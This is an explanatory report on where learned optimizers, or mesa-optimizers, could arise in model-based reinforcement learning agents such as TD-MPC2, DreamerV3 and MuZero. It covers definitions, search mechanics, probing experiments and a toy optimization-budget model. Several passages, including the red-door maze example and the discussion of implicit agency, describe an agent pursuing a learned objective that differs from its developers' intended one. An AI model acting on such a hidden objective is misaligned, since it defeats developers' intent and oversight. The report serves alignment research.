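# Where learned optimization can arise in model-based agents outside the world model

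## What is a learned optimizer, and which parts of a model-based agent could contain one?

A model-based agent is a program that predicts what its actions would lead to and uses those predictions to choose what to do. For example, a chess program might explore possible sequences of moves before making one, and a robot controller might simulate many movements before sending one to the motors. Most such agents are trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They usually contain several neural networks, whose inner workings are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

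A model-based agent normally includes a search, a procedure that goes through options and keeps the good ones, usually written by engineers. But training could also produce a search that nobody wrote, because a network that searches may do its task better than one that doesn't. Such a network is a learned optimizer, also called a "mesa-optimizer" in research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The worry is that a search might run where no one planned for one, and that it might look for something other than what the developers wanted. In model-based agents, this worry is mostly about the world model, the part that makes the predictions, but any of the agent's other trained parts could in principle contain a learned optimizer.

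### Two objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Producing good results is not enough. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. An ordinary image classifier isn't an optimizer either, because training has tuned it to make few errors and it then computes an answer without searching.

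Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors, is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that runs something like a planning algorithm, which is also an optimizer, then one optimizer has produced another. Hubinger and colleagues caution that the second optimizer is the network itself, because of the algorithm it runs, and not a small agent inside it. They give the example of TreeQN, a network that performs a tree search as part of working out how good each action is. TreeQN's designers built the search in deliberately, but training might also produce a similar algorithm in a network that wasn't designed to search.

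The base objective is the loss or reward on which developers train the network. The learned objective (or "mesa-objective") is the standard by which a learned optimizer scores its options. Nobody writes the learned objective, because training checks only the network's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two objectives with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training can't distinguish them. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a blue door, get lost, or navigate skilfully to the red objects. In the last case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze, but its objective is not the one its developers intended.

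A network with a simple trained reflex to steer towards red would fail in the maze in the same way, with no search and no stored objective. Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, "behavioral objective", for whatever goal an observer would infer from behavior alone, and they note that even a bottle cap has one. Finding out whether the agent in the maze is a learned optimizer therefore requires examining its internal computation.

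In a neighbouring field, a "learned optimizer" is a trained rule for changing a network's weights during training, intended to replace standard hand-designed rules such as Adam. *Celo2* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an inner problem uses the candidate rule to train a network and an outer problem improves the rule according to how well that training went. The rule in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) has 37,389 parameters, and after being trained on four small network-and-dataset pairs, it can train language and vision models that were not among them. Hubinger and colleagues call this deliberate training of an optimizer meta-optimization and set it aside, since they are concerned with optimization that arises because it helps with some other task. From here on, this report uses "learned optimizer" only in that second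 sense.

### One decision, step by step

TD-MPC2 is an agent for continuous control that has the parts that matter here, and several agents of 2026 keep its layout. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained one version to perform 80 different tasks with a single set of weights. Suppose the agent controls a robot arm that has to reach a cup.

First an encoder turns the sensor readings into a latent state, a compact list of numbers $z$ that stands for the situation. Then come the proposals. The policy network, a network that gives each available action a probability, suggests some sequences of movements, and the planner adds others at random. The world model rolls each sequence forward: from a latent state and an action it predicts the next latent state and the reward. In *DPMPC* (2026), a recent agent of this type, the score of a candidate is the reward it collects over a short horizon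 of $H$ steps plus an estimate $U$ of how well things would go afterwards, roughly

$$R(z_0,a_0)+R(z_1,a_1)+\dots+R(z_{H-1},a_{H-1})+U(z_H),$$

where later terms usually count for somewhat less. The value function supplies $U$. Without it the planner would see no difference between an arm that ends up near the cup and one that ends up jammed against the table, if neither had touched the cup by step $H$.

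The planner in these agents is commonly Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). It samples random action sequences, gives more weight to those that score well, shifts its sampling towards them, and repeats this for a few rounds. The arm then makes the first movement, and planning starts over from the new readings. In the notation of *Fast World Planner* (2026), the encoder, dynamics, reward and value models all have trained parameters, whereas the MPPI planner has settings, such as the number of rounds and a "temperature" that controls how much more weight the best sequences get.

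Training gives each network its own target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the main losses of the TD-MPC family to three squared errors:

- $(\hat r_t-r_t)^2$, the gap between predicted and actual reward;
- $(\hat Q(z_t,a_t)-y_t)^2$, the gap between the value estimate and a target $y_t$, which adds the rewards of the next step or steps to the value estimated for the state that follows;
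- $\lVert\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2$, the gap between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder produced a moment later.

The policy network learns to propose actions that have high value-function estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its output as an "amortized" proposal, meaning that the computation needed to find good actions happens during training, so the network can then propose an action immediately instead of searching for one in each case.

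DreamerV3, the agent of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), trains its policy network on trajectories that its world model generates. The trained policy then chooses actions directly, normally without planning. DreamerV3's encoder is also the clearest example of an inference network. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains, the dynamics predictor first gives a probability distribution over the hidden state from memory alone, and the encoder then revises this distribution using the new image. This revision is inference in the statistical sense, and it is also amortized.

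AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, needs no learned world model because its programmers could write down the rules. It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a hand-written planner that grows a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Its successor, MuZero, learns the model as well. The definition in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) covers both systems. A model is anything that lets a program return to the same situation and try another action, and an agent counts as model-based reinforcement learning if it uses a model, learned or given, together with a learned policy or value function.

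| Component | Receives | Outputs | Training signal | Learned or hand-written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Latent state and an action | Next latent state, predicted reward | Error against what happened next | Usually learned; hand-written where the rules are known |
| Planner | Latent state, proposals, access to the world model and value function | An action or a short sequence of actions | Usually none | Usually hand-written |
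| Policy network | Latent state | Probabilities for actions, or a proposed action | Estimated future reward, or agreement with the planner's choices | Learned |
| Value function | Latent state, sometimes with an action | Estimate of future reward | Error against rewards plus a later estimate | Learned |
| Inference network | Observation, often with a memory of earlier ones | Latent state, or a distribution over it | Usually the world model's: how well the latent states support prediction | Learned |

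The agent therefore has no single base objective. Training optimizes the policy network to get reward and the value function to estimate reward accurately. If a search arose inside the value function, training would have kept it because it improved those estimates.

### Why suspicion falls on the world model

A model that predicts the world well has to predict the agents in it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that forecasting what a person will do may require running something close to human judgment, including human motives, and that a system with the machinery to reason about optimization could reuse it to optimize. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design to address this danger in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish predicting agents from being one, and they worry about "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer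 specified. They propose training the predictor so that the consequences of its predictions never feed back into training as a reward. Under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers only the predictor, and they say that someone could still make it part of an agent. They keep rewards for outcomes away from the predictor, but a model-based agent's policy network is ordinarily trained on those rewards. The value function also learns from rewards, though only to predict them. If rewarding outcomes encourages hidden goals, these two components are at least as much at risk as the world model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general worry using an imaginary agent called Emmy, who might "spin up other optimizers as subroutines, either intentionally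 or unintentionally", and that worry is not specific to prediction.

A learned optimizer's position in the agent also determines how it can affect behavior. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, because it approximates what would happen, and the planner normative, because it picks what to do. Confusing the two makes it hard to tell whether a failure came from wrong predictions or a wrong objective. An optimizer in the world model could affect the agent's actions only through its predictions. An optimizer in the policy network would influence which actions the planner considers, and in an agent like DreamerV3 it would choose the actions directly.

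### Does it have to search?

Not everyone defines optimizers by search. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization process. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. For example, a heat-seeking missile might track its target with a simple world model but steer by a formula, without comparing any plans. A thermostat is a simpler control process, and a plant is a more complex one. None of these meets the search-based 2019 definition. A chess program does, because it plays its one game (control) by searching through many possible moves (selection).

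In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that the line is hard to draw. Methods range from brute-force search to heuristic search, methods that exploit a problem's structure (such as binary search), calculus, which finds a solution directly, decision trees, and finally lookup tables. Demski would count the whole range, arguing that a controller is as worrying as an equally effective searcher. The researcher Richard Ngo objected that this would include any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are entirely short-sighted, but did not settle what that means.

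Demski seems right that a policy network that steers badly can do as much damage by reflex as by search. But Ngo's objection is decisive for anyone who wants to know *where* in an agent optimization has arisen, because every well-trained policy network meets the broad definition, however it works internally. An experiment could at least test whether a network meets the narrow one.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a feed-forward network is poorly suited to a search like MCTS, which repeats the same step many times. The network passes its input through each layer once, so it would have to learn a separate copy of the step for each repetition. A network with $n$ layers that managed only $n$ steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used the space for good heuristics. The essay compares such a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts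 built over years of calculation but hardly calculates during the move itself. A feed-forward network therefore probably contains a mix of heuristics with some search-like pieces, rather than a separate "optimizer module".

The essay predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit) will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. One of its writers agreed in the discussion that finding such an algorithm would change their mind. A commenter replied that a network might well include a repeated search routine if it lowered the loss on many tasks at once. The essay also says its reasoning would need rethinking for recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. This is a large exception because recurrent networks are common in reinforcement learning. The argument is also against a tidy module, which the 2019 definition does not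 require.

A search might be hard to recognize. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that a chess player often searches through threats to be met instead of moves, so an experimenter looking only for candidate moves would miss the search.

### Four tests

These definitions suggest four questions to put to any trained component. No single work sets them out as one list.

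1. **Does it represent future steps?** The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations.
2. **Does it use them causally?** If an experimenter alters the representation of a future step, the component's output should change accordingly.
3. **Does it compare alternatives?** It should evaluate futures that it then does not choose, and the choice should depend on the comparison.
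4. **Does it score them by an objective of its own?** There should be a standard inside the component that decides which option wins.

A component that passes the first two tests has look-ahead. If it also passes the third, it has internal search. It must pass all four to be a learned optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. A reflex-driven controller could fail all four tests and still be dangerous.

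The step from the first test to the second is easy to skip. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many future numbers from it even though the model isn't planning. Probes can also detect the wrong feature. NicholasKees and janus note that a probe that appears to find "king safety" inside AlphaZero may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with it.

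Evidence for the third test is harder to get because the futures it concerns never happen. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a probe could use a language model's activations to identify the path the model did not take through a small symbolic world. The probe got both members of a matched pair right 2 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Follow-up work showed that a probe that can identify the chosen option may find the unchosen target by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds with the same choice and candidate labels but switched which unchosen path continued, so that elimination could give no better than 50 percent accuracy. The probe scored 52.1 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Sion does not take this as proof that the model ignored the alternatives, since a different method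 might have found them.

The most promising sign for the fourth test is what NicholasKees and janus call retargetability. A general search procedure takes its target as an input, so changing the target redirects the search without changing the rest of the procedure. If the agent in the maze holds "red" as such a target, an experimenter who finds it and replaces it with "blue" should see the agent plan competent routes to blue things. An objective can count as the component's own even if it matches the base objective. "Reach a door" would pass as well as "reach something red", provided the network stores it and uses it to choose.

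## What do MuZero's search and its networks each contribute?

Programmers wrote the search in DeepMind's MuZero by hand, while training produced the model, policy network and value function that the search uses. How much room those networks have to learn a second search that nobody designed depends partly on how much of MuZero's skill the hand-written search already supplies.

### Three functions and a tree

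MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, which consults the rules of the game at three points in its search: to find the position that follows a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a learned model. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the position actually on the board. Deeper in the tree it has only three trained functions to go on:

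- The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$. In chess the input covers the last 100 board positions, and in Atari video games it covers the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$.
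- The prediction function $f$ computes a policy and a value from any hidden state: $\mathbf p^k,v^k=f(s^k)$.

In TD-MPC2's terms, $h$ is the encoder, $g$ is the world model, and $f$ combines the policy network and the value function. Superscripts give the number of imagined steps, so $s^3$ represents the situation after three imagined moves.

The search builds a tree whose nodes are hidden states. Each branch stands for an action $a$ at a state $s$. It keeps a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$, and the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability that the policy network gave the action. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation has three stages:

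1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches an action it has not tried.
2. *Expansion.* The dynamics function computes the reward and hidden state that follow from this action, the prediction function computes a policy and a value for the new state, and the search adds the state to the tree.
3. *Backup.* The search carries the new value back along the path and averages it into the $Q$ of every branch it used. If the new state lies at depth $l$, the estimate for a node at depth $k$ is

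$$G^k=r^{k+1}+\gamma r^{k+2}+\dots+\gamma^{l-k-1}r^l+\gamma^{l-k}v^l,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. In board games there are no rewards along the way and $\gamma$ is 1, so $G^k$ is simply the value of the new position.

The score in the selection stage comes from a formula known as PUCT. If $n$ is the number of visits to all the actions at $s$ together, the search picks the action that maximizes

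$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt n}{1+N(s,a)},\qquad\text{where}\quad c=1.25+\log\frac{n+19{,}653}{19{,}652}.$$

$Q$ is higher for actions that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for actions that the policy network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. The logarithm makes little difference at MuZero's usual scale, adding only about 0.04 to the 1.25 after 800 visits.

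Suppose the search has passed through a node and on to one of its three actions 25 times. MuZero rescales values to lie between 0 and 1, so the numbers might look like this:

| Action | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.03 |

C's bonus is $0.20\times 5/(1+1)\times 1.25$, or about 0.63, which puts it first even though its average value is the lowest. If the search tries C again and gets a value of only 0.20, C's average drops to 0.30, its visit count rises to 2, and its score falls to 0.73, just below B's. The next simulation then goes to A. The search therefore occasionally retries an action with a low average value, but most simulations go to actions that keep returning high values.

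After the last simulation, MuZero samples its real move in proportion to the visit counts at the root. As training goes on, a temperature setting brings this choice closer to always taking the most visited move.

### What the networks learn to match

The training data come from games that MuZero played with this search. Training picks a moment $t$ in a stored game, encodes it with $h$, and runs $g$ forward for $K=5$ steps along the actions that MuZero really took. At each step it compares the predictions with the record:

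$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+l^p(\pi_{t+k},\mathbf p^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward $u$ and is omitted for board games. The value term compares $v$ with a target $z$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the discounted rewards from the next ten steps and the search's value estimate for the state after them. The policy term compares $\mathbf p$ with $\pi$, the share of search visits each action received. The last term penalizes large weights.

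In the example above, a search that stopped after 25 visits would give the policy network a target of 60, 36 and 4 percent for the three actions, compared with the network's own output of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Gradient descent moves the network towards the target, so the next search starts from a better prior. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) classifies this loop as a form of approximate policy iteration, in which planning improves the policy that guides later planning.

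So the policy output has an unusual base objective, because its own loss term contains no reward and measures only agreement with a search. The network has to reach that agreement in one pass, whereas the search took hundreds of simulations. At unrolled step $k$, the target $\pi_{t+k}$ comes from a search that started with the real observation at time $t+k$, but the network has received only the observations up to $t$ and the actions since. The dynamics function must therefore produce a state from which $f$ can predict the policy a search would produce in a position the network has not observed.

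### A model that never has to predict the picture

MuZero's loss has no term for predicting future observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require the hidden state to match the true state of the game, or to contain enough information to redraw the screen. They write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make planning most accurate.

The theory behind this is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) set out in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states, and looks one step ahead:

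$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma v(S')\big].$$

Here $A$ is an action drawn from the policy and $S'$ is the state that follows. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every policy and function in the set. Such a model can still be wrong about many other aspects of the environment.

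If the set includes all policies and all functions, however, only a perfect model qualifies. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed requiring only that the model give the right long-run value for each policy in the set, $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$. Many different models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy. For example, if a video game has a scrolling background that never affects the score, a proper value-equivalent model may let the background do anything. The paper proves that if a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy, an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the real environment.

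Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss minimizes an upper bound on the error in this sense, but this doesn't mean that MuZero ends up with such a model. The paper points out that the guarantee is fragile, because planning in the model may miss the only optimal policy if the set leaves out just that one deterministic policy. MuZero's records cover only the policies it has followed, which leaves out most policies and probably the best ones.

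### Is the dynamics function a world model or part of the planner?

The distinction between a descriptive world model and a normative planner is unclear in MuZero, because its hidden states have to support predictions of reward, which is a fact about the game, and predictions of what the planner will choose. Suppose a hidden state in chess encoded that a certain knight is trapped and that the search will devote most of its visits to rescuing it. Encoding this would lower the loss at least as well as recording exactly where every pawn stands.

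In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength although its network used 16 residual blocks (small groups of layers) for each position in the tree, where AlphaZero's used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may be caching computation in the tree, so that each further use of the dynamics function deepens its analysis of the position. This is plausible because AlphaZero evaluates every position from scratch with 20 blocks, while a MuZero state at depth 5 has passed through the 16 blocks of $h$ and then five times through the 16 blocks of $g$, for a total of 96 blocks in sequence. But the evidence is one comparison of playing strength between two agents that also differ in other ways, and it doesn't show what the extra computation does.

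Hamrick and colleagues built an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's dynamics function was a recurrent network from earlier research on planning without a separate model. If that network does plan, the agent's "world model" contained a planner before the tree search began.

Experimenters also have to decide what to look for in a hidden state. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that the same probe can't evaluate both latent states meant for forecasting and those meant for deciding, because they compress different information. A probe could read piece positions perfectly from MuZero's hidden states and still miss any information stored there about which move to play.

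### Does the search matter more in training or in play?

To separate MuZero's uses of search, Hamrick and colleagues switched deep search on or off when computing the policy targets, when choosing actions during training, and when choosing actions in the final test. With deep search off, the targets came from looking one step ahead and the actions came straight from the policy network. They ran each version on eight tasks: the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a toy version called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

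| Deep search for the targets | Deep search for acting in training | Deep search in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

An agent that trained with the search and then played without it kept about 90 percent of the score in the median task. Most of the search's benefit came during training, when it produced better targets and better games. The comparison with the weakest agent is slightly unfair, since that agent also learned to predict one step ahead instead of five.

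Without search at test time, scores fell far below the median in two environments, to 32.6 in Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and 55.5 in Go. In Go, the agent won 40 percent of games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, compared with 72 percent with search. The share of Sokoban puzzles solved fell less, from 97 to 85 percent, and the score in Hero did not fall.

The value of using search to supply training targets is clearest in Sokoban, where the agent scored 69.4 when the search supplied only the targets and 0 when it only chose actions in training. In Hero and Minipacman, by contrast, the agent did best when the search chose actions in training but did not supply the targets, scoring slightly higher than the full MuZero.

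Deep search trees were often unnecessary. Agents trained with trees only two steps deep still learned reasonable policies in Sokoban and even in Go, although results in Go improved steadily with depth. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the agent worse. Extra search at test time often didn't help either. With 625 simulations per move, the median agent scored 4.7 points below its usual level. Even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, a larger search typically added only about 2 points.

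They also tested Minipacman agents in unfamiliar mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt performance beyond that. Searching with the simulator helped more, but the agents still performed well below what direct training on such mazes would have achieved. They conclude that search can't help an agent much if its policy and value function don't themselves generalize. They also suspect that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, require less planning than people assume.

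Schrittwieser and colleagues, who designed MuZero, had already seen a similar division. In Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone, and its performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. They inferred that the policy network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search" by the end of training. In full-size Go, however, longer searches kept improving play. They also tested how search contributes to training by replacing it with Q-learning, a standard method with no planning, in Ms. Pacman. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

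Byravan and colleagues (2022) report the same kind of transfer outside games in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*. They amortized the planning by training a policy to reproduce a model-based planner's choices, with no loss of performance. This shows that a network can reproduce the planner's behaviour, but not whether the network itself plans, because learned habits could produce the same choices in familiar situations.

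### How reliable is the learned model?

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, checked whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions actually earned.

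The predictions for the agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily with sequence length, even within the range that training covers (10 steps in the first two tasks and 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

The model's error was larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The researchers tested this by ranking every possible sequence of a fixed length, 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and found large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. These errors limit what search can discover, because if the model gives a much better strategy the wrong score, searching deeper in the same model won't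 reveal that the strategy is better.

To isolate the learned model's contribution to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model and ran the search with and without the policy network's prior. Without the prior, every action started with an equal chance. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but did far worse than the same search with a perfect model, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning in the learned model did somewhat better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never beat it in Breakout.

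The full agents in Breakout did play better with search than without it, so the value network probably supplied much of that gain.

In AlphaZero, the prior saves simulations by pointing the search at promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search on actions that resemble past play, where the model has data and predicts better. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues measured smaller prediction errors along the paths explored by search with the prior than by search without it. They speculate that MuZero's model may matter less as a simulator than as extra computation that gives the agent a richer representation of policies and values. That would fit the caching idea from Go.

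These were small networks on simple tasks, though, and the Go results are a reason not to generalize too far. There, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that searching with the learned model matched searching with a perfect one, even with about ten seconds of thinking per move when training had used a tenth of a second. That search had the prior to guide it, so the two findings don't conflict. A model can be excellent along the lines that a strong player would consider and useless elsewhere. (What wrong priors and values do to a search is a separate problem: with Hamrick and colleagues' agents, a breadth-first search that ignored the prior collapsed even when it had a perfect simulator.)

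### What do the hidden states contain?

Two groups have studied what MuZero's dynamics function represents. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plotted the four-number hidden state of a MuZero model trained on MountainCar, a task in which a car, described only by its position and speed, has to reach a goal. Training on reward alone recovered most of the map of positions and speeds, but distorted it. States that looked similar but had very different values were far apart, because the car could not get from one to the other without a long detour.

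They then traced one successful run through the hidden space twice, first by encoding every real observation with the representation function, then by encoding only the first observation and using the dynamics function to predict the later states. The two paths represented the same events but passed through completely different regions. MuZero's loss allows this because it never compares encoded states with predicted ones. A probe trained on encoded states therefore can't be expected to work on predicted ones.

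The imagined states were still useful. When de Vries and colleagues let the agents see the car only once every ten steps, all of them still solved the task. One version, trained with an additional loss that pulled the imagined states towards the encoded ones, solved it with gaps of 200 steps. This loss sped up learning in MountainCar but brought no benefit in CartPole, where rewards are frequent.

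In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder alongside MuZero to turn its hidden states back into pictures. They tested it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and MuZero played about as well with the decoder as without it. In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures became inaccurate sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

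MuZero doesn't check for legal moves or finished games inside its search tree, so in Gomoku the search sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or kept playing after Black had won. The boards decoded from these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black's win, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end of the game.

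MuZero's training encourages this by treating a finished game as a state that never changes. Still, the hidden state retained the game's outcome after it had lost most of the information about the board, which is the kind of trade-off that value equivalence permits.

Guei and colleagues point to the averaging in the backup stage to explain how MuZero plays so well with a model that drifts. In Go, the errors of single imagined values grew with depth, but some values were too high and others too low, so their average was much closer to the truth. The researchers describe this as planning correcting the model's errors, which is a little generous, because averaging cancels errors only if they fall on both sides of the true value. In Pong, where the errors were mostly in one direction, averaging more values made no significant difference. The test also averaged values along recorded games as a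 stand-in for real search trees.

The playing results are consistent with this reading. Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with larger searches, while Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### What later agents change

MuZero is still the standard example of a latent world model built for planning, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents it as the framework for such models. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero-style learning in a classical control setting whose linear dynamics and quadratic costs make it simple enough for proofs. The paper keeps MuZero's central idea of learning the dynamics only indirectly, by predicting costs, values and actions at future steps.

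The main change in the agents people build is a consistency loss, which pulls each imagined state towards the state the encoder produces from the real observation at the same time step. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor designed to learn from little data, added one to MuZero. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* describes both as trained only on reward and policy, which omits this loss. The TD-MPC family, still in use in 2026, also has a consistency loss, and none of its three main losses trains the world model to predict what the planner will choose.

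A consistency loss constrains hidden optimization more than a decoder does. A decoder only requires the hidden state to include the information needed to reconstruct the observation, so the state can hold other things too. This may be why Hamrick and colleagues found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations left the role of planning unchanged. A consistency loss penalizes any difference between a state that has passed through the dynamics network $g$ five times and one that the encoder computes in a single pass. This discourages analysis that builds up from step to step. The encoder can still do some analysis of its own, because the imagined states can match the result.

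### Where would an unplanned search have room?

By the end of training, MuZero's policy network accounts for most of the skill in the Atari games and in most of the control tasks, while in Go the hand-written search still adds a lot at every move. The policy network learned by imitating that search, so it could have learned to do a search of its own. Simple heuristics would reproduce most of the search's choices, but they are likely to fail in positions where the right move depends on one particular sequence of replies. A network that worked through some of those replies internally would have a lower loss. Training would keep such a mechanism because its choices matched those of the hand-written search, whatever standard it used to score its options. Researchers could look for one in the chess program Leela, whose policy network learns from similar targets.

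The value function and the policy network use the same hidden state, so any look-ahead that $h$ performed for one would be available to the other.

The dynamics function has the longest chain of computation and, in the original MuZero, almost no restrictions on what it stores. But on any path through the tree, it receives only one action at a time. The hand-written search code keeps the visit counts and average values of the other branches, and these never enter the hidden state. To compare alternatives, the dynamics function would have to generate them itself, during an update meant to return the result of a single action.

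The experiments on MuZero don't settle whether any of this happens. Decoding a future board from an imagined state meets the first of the four tests, but only trivially, because the designers built the dynamics function to represent the future. A more informative experiment would examine $s^0$, the hidden state at the root, before the first simulation runs. In a Gomoku position with two plausible moves, an experimenter could look in $s^0$ for the opponent's best reply to the move that the policy rates lower, erase that information, and see whether the probabilities of the two moves change. If they did, the network would be using information about what follows the lower-rated move before the hand-written search had started.

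## If the search is written by hand, why would a network learn another?

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that writing the search by hand might make the networks around it less likely to learn an optimizer of their own. If programmers supply the search and the network supplies only the objective, the network has less optimizing left to do. Their example is hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, the kind MuZero uses. The suggestion is a conjecture that they did not test.

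### A budget for optimization

The conjecture rests on the argument that doing a task well requires some minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training can provide these bits in advance by tuning heuristics into the network's weights, or the network can provide them as it runs by searching. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need to search to play it. In Go, most positions are new, and heuristics have to work across all of them, while a search only has to handle the current position.

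In their toy model, training picks the amount of internal search that gives the most bits in each situation:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad\text{with}\quad P-f(x)\ge 0.$$

- $N$ is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- $P$ is the total number of bits that training can provide, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
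- $x$ is the number of bits that the network provides by its own search in each situation, and $x^*$ is the best value of $x$.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to build a network capable of that search.

Training uses the remaining $P-f(x)$ bits for heuristics, and these must be divided among all $N$ situations. The search contributes its full $x$ bits in every situation, because the network runs it again each time.

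Suppose, with invented numbers, that $P=1000$ and $f(x)=10x^2$. Raising $x$ by one bit then removes about $20x/N$ bits of heuristics in each situation, so the best value is $x=N/20$ if the budget allows it.

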